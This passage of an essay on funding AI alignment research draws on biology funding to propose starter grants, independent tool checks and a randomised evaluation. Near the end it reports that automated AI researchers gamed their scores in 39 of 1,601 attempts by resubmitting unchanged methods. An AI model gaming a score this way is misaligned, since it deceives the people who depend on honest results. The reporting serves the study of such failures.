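In Myers's study of NIH calls, a call's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered much more than the money it offered. The sample is large and the evidence fairly strong, though the exact amount needed to get a scientist to switch topics depends on his model. The starter grants should therefore go mainly to established researchers whose methods already fit a problem, even if they have never worked on AI. The Alignment Project did this when it funded a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply theories of incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

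Applicants wouldn't need earlier results in alignment. IDG's pilot grants also didn't require preliminary data, but nobody has published the share that led to larger awards, so the evidence for dropping this requirement is weak. The first three months of funding would cover learning the field. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, which protects public money but could deter a small group new to the subject.

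Early-career newcomers face a different risk, since junior biologists who studied little-known genes seem to have had more trouble becoming independent researchers. A short grant would only postpone that problem. The larger packages would go to people whose university has already offered them a permanent post or a path to one, much like the start-up funding for new academic laboratories in Coefficient's call. The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Astral Codex Ten also describes, plans to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January.

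### Checking the tools before release

The case for independent checks is the strongest that biology offers, because so many commercial antibodies failed when Ayoubi and colleagues tested them.

A group that had no part in making a tool would test it. To test a detector for some flaw, the group would run it on models with the flaw and matched models without it. Ten models without the flaw would be too few, because if the detector wrongly flagged one of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 45 percent. With four false alarms among 40 such models, the upper limit is about 24 percent. The group would also try the tool on a second family of models and publish the results whether or not the tool passed.

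### A randomised test of the tools

The funder sorts the 60 problems into 30 pairs with similar subjects and similar amounts of earlier work, then tosses a coin to decide which problem in each pair gets a tool. Some problems will be going through a lull, but randomisation spreads these evenly between the two halves. Each half also gets 20 starter grants, so any difference between them should come from the tools.

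Before the coin tosses, the funder registers the main outcome, which is the number of outside projects on each problem in the two years after the tools are released. Projects by the funder's own grantees don't count. The people who classify projects don't know which problems received tools. A problem stays in the tool half even if its tool fails the checks, because the problems with working tools may be easier ones. If 24 of the 30 tools pass and each raises outside work by 50 percent, the average rise across all 30 problems is 40 percent.

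The smallest effect that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting, as a ratio between the two halves, is roughly

exp(2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)),

where *n* is the number of problems in each half and *s* measures how much problems vary for other reasons (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the count). If *s* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.44, a rise of 44 percent. That is larger than most effects in biology. Opening up the engineered mice raised citations by 20 to 40 percent, and AlphaFold2 raised research on unsolved proteins by 16 to 25 percent on average. To detect a 20 percent rise, the funder would need about 236 problems, more than twice the 105 research areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Several funders could pool their lists, but they would still have far fewer problems than biologists have proteins.

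The funder can still compare the tools with the grants that the same money would buy. The tools, checks and updates cost $10.5 million, enough for 105 more starter grants. If each problem would otherwise attract ten outside projects in two years, the 30 tools would have to raise that number by 35 percent to produce 105 additional projects. This comparison slightly favours grants, because some grantees would have done the work anyway. It also ignores what other funders pay for the outside projects.

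The program would count as a failure if any of these happened:

- Outside projects rose by less than 35 percent relative to the problems without tools.
- Fewer than 20 of the 30 tools passed their checks.
- Independent groups could not reproduce at least half of a random sample of the new results.

Missing the 35 percent mark would be a reason to stop paying for tools, but it wouldn't prove that tools have no effect. An estimated rise of 10 percent would be compatible with anything from a 15 percent fall to a 42 percent rise. The reproduction standard is there because MELK attracted plenty of research on a mistaken premise.

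Researchers might also leave the problems without tools to work on those with them. Suppose each problem would have had ten projects, but the tools raise the number to 13 for each problem that has them and lower it to eight for each problem that doesn't. Comparing the two groups would suggest a gain of five projects per pair of problems, when total work rose by only one project per pair. Funders could help detect this shift by checking whether work on the problems without tools grows more slowly than work on similar problems outside the list.

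### A date for stopping

The funder would spend six months on the list, a year building and checking tools, two years counting projects and six months making a decision. New spending on tools would then end unless the program had met its targets. IDG ran for about ten years without a published comparison of this kind. That is a reason to set the decision date early, though the evidence from biology doesn't show how long to wait. Two years is enough to see whether researchers changed topic, but probably not whether they solved anything important.

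Funders should set aside the money for the final count at the start, because later funding is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of Coefficient's money to stock market listings by AI companies. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several major safety funders would lose heavily if AI companies' valuations collapsed. Public programs can also change course. The AI Security Institute had planned a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but by August the institute, in *The Alignment Project*, described a similar program that year as "unlikely".

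### Questions that expire

A human protein will be the same in 20 years, so a good probe for it stays useful. AI models change within months, and AISI warns that methods that work on today's systems may fail on later ones. If researchers typically use a model for two years and a tool for it takes one year to build, they can use the tool for only one year.

Because AI models change quickly, the funder should ask for the code and data needed to rebuild each tool, and the budget includes $50,000 per tool for one update. The funder should also ask the panels whether each problem is likely to matter for more capable systems. The pace of change also weakens the randomised test, because by the fourth year the results would measure how researchers responded to tools made for models that many of them had stopped using.

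### Laboratories that control access

Any well-equipped laboratory can make a human protein from its published gene sequence, but only a few companies can supply the most capable AI models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October a British minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An academic with a starter grant can't count on access when even a government institute can't.

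Contract terms alone held back research on the Celera genes, and the evidence for this is unusually strong because the timing of their release was nearly random. The program should therefore build its tools for models that anyone can download. Companies sometimes support work on these models. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on them (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). For problems that appear only in restricted models, the funder would need written promises of access for the full two years, with no company veto over publication. If it can't get them, it should drop the problem before the coin tosses.

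AI companies also help pay for alignment research. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and each member of the coalition may score applications by its own criteria. As with drug companies in the SGC, this arrangement could bring in useful expertise or steer money toward the members' concerns. Publishing each member's scores would make it easier to tell which is happening.

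### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems might also make it much cheaper to start work on an unfamiliar problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). The study came out in August from Anthropic, its fellows program and the University of California, Berkeley.

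For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The copies shared their results and tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

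A model whose benchmark score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 closed 50 percent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closed 50, 50 and 4 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, its geometric mean would be 22 percent, while its ordinary average would be 35 percent. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the automated researchers.

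For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

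The people had only one attempt, though, while the best automated method was picked from roughly 150. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the advantage, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method to get a lucky score. None of these became a reported result, but a system that tried harder to hide its cheating might have succeeded.

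The low cost matters most for a funder. Running five automated researchers for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs about $960, not counting the compute used to train the models. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea didn't improve their results. For a problem with good benchmarks, funders may soon not need to pay an expert to change topic.

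The study doesn't show the same for problems without benchmarks. Chen and colleagues left out eliciting latent knowledge because success is hard to judge, and they acknowledge that automated researchers have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or rare. The automated researchers also tended to follow the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Cheap automated research could therefore widen the gap between problems that are easy to measure and those that aren't.

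Once a problem has a benchmark, one group with automated researchers could produce dozens of papers on it in a week. This is a reason to spend the starter grants on people who can define a neglected problem and build a trustworthy benchmark for it, and to leave more of the search for fixes to automated researchers. It is also why the randomised test counts the number of projects by separate groups instead of the number of papers.
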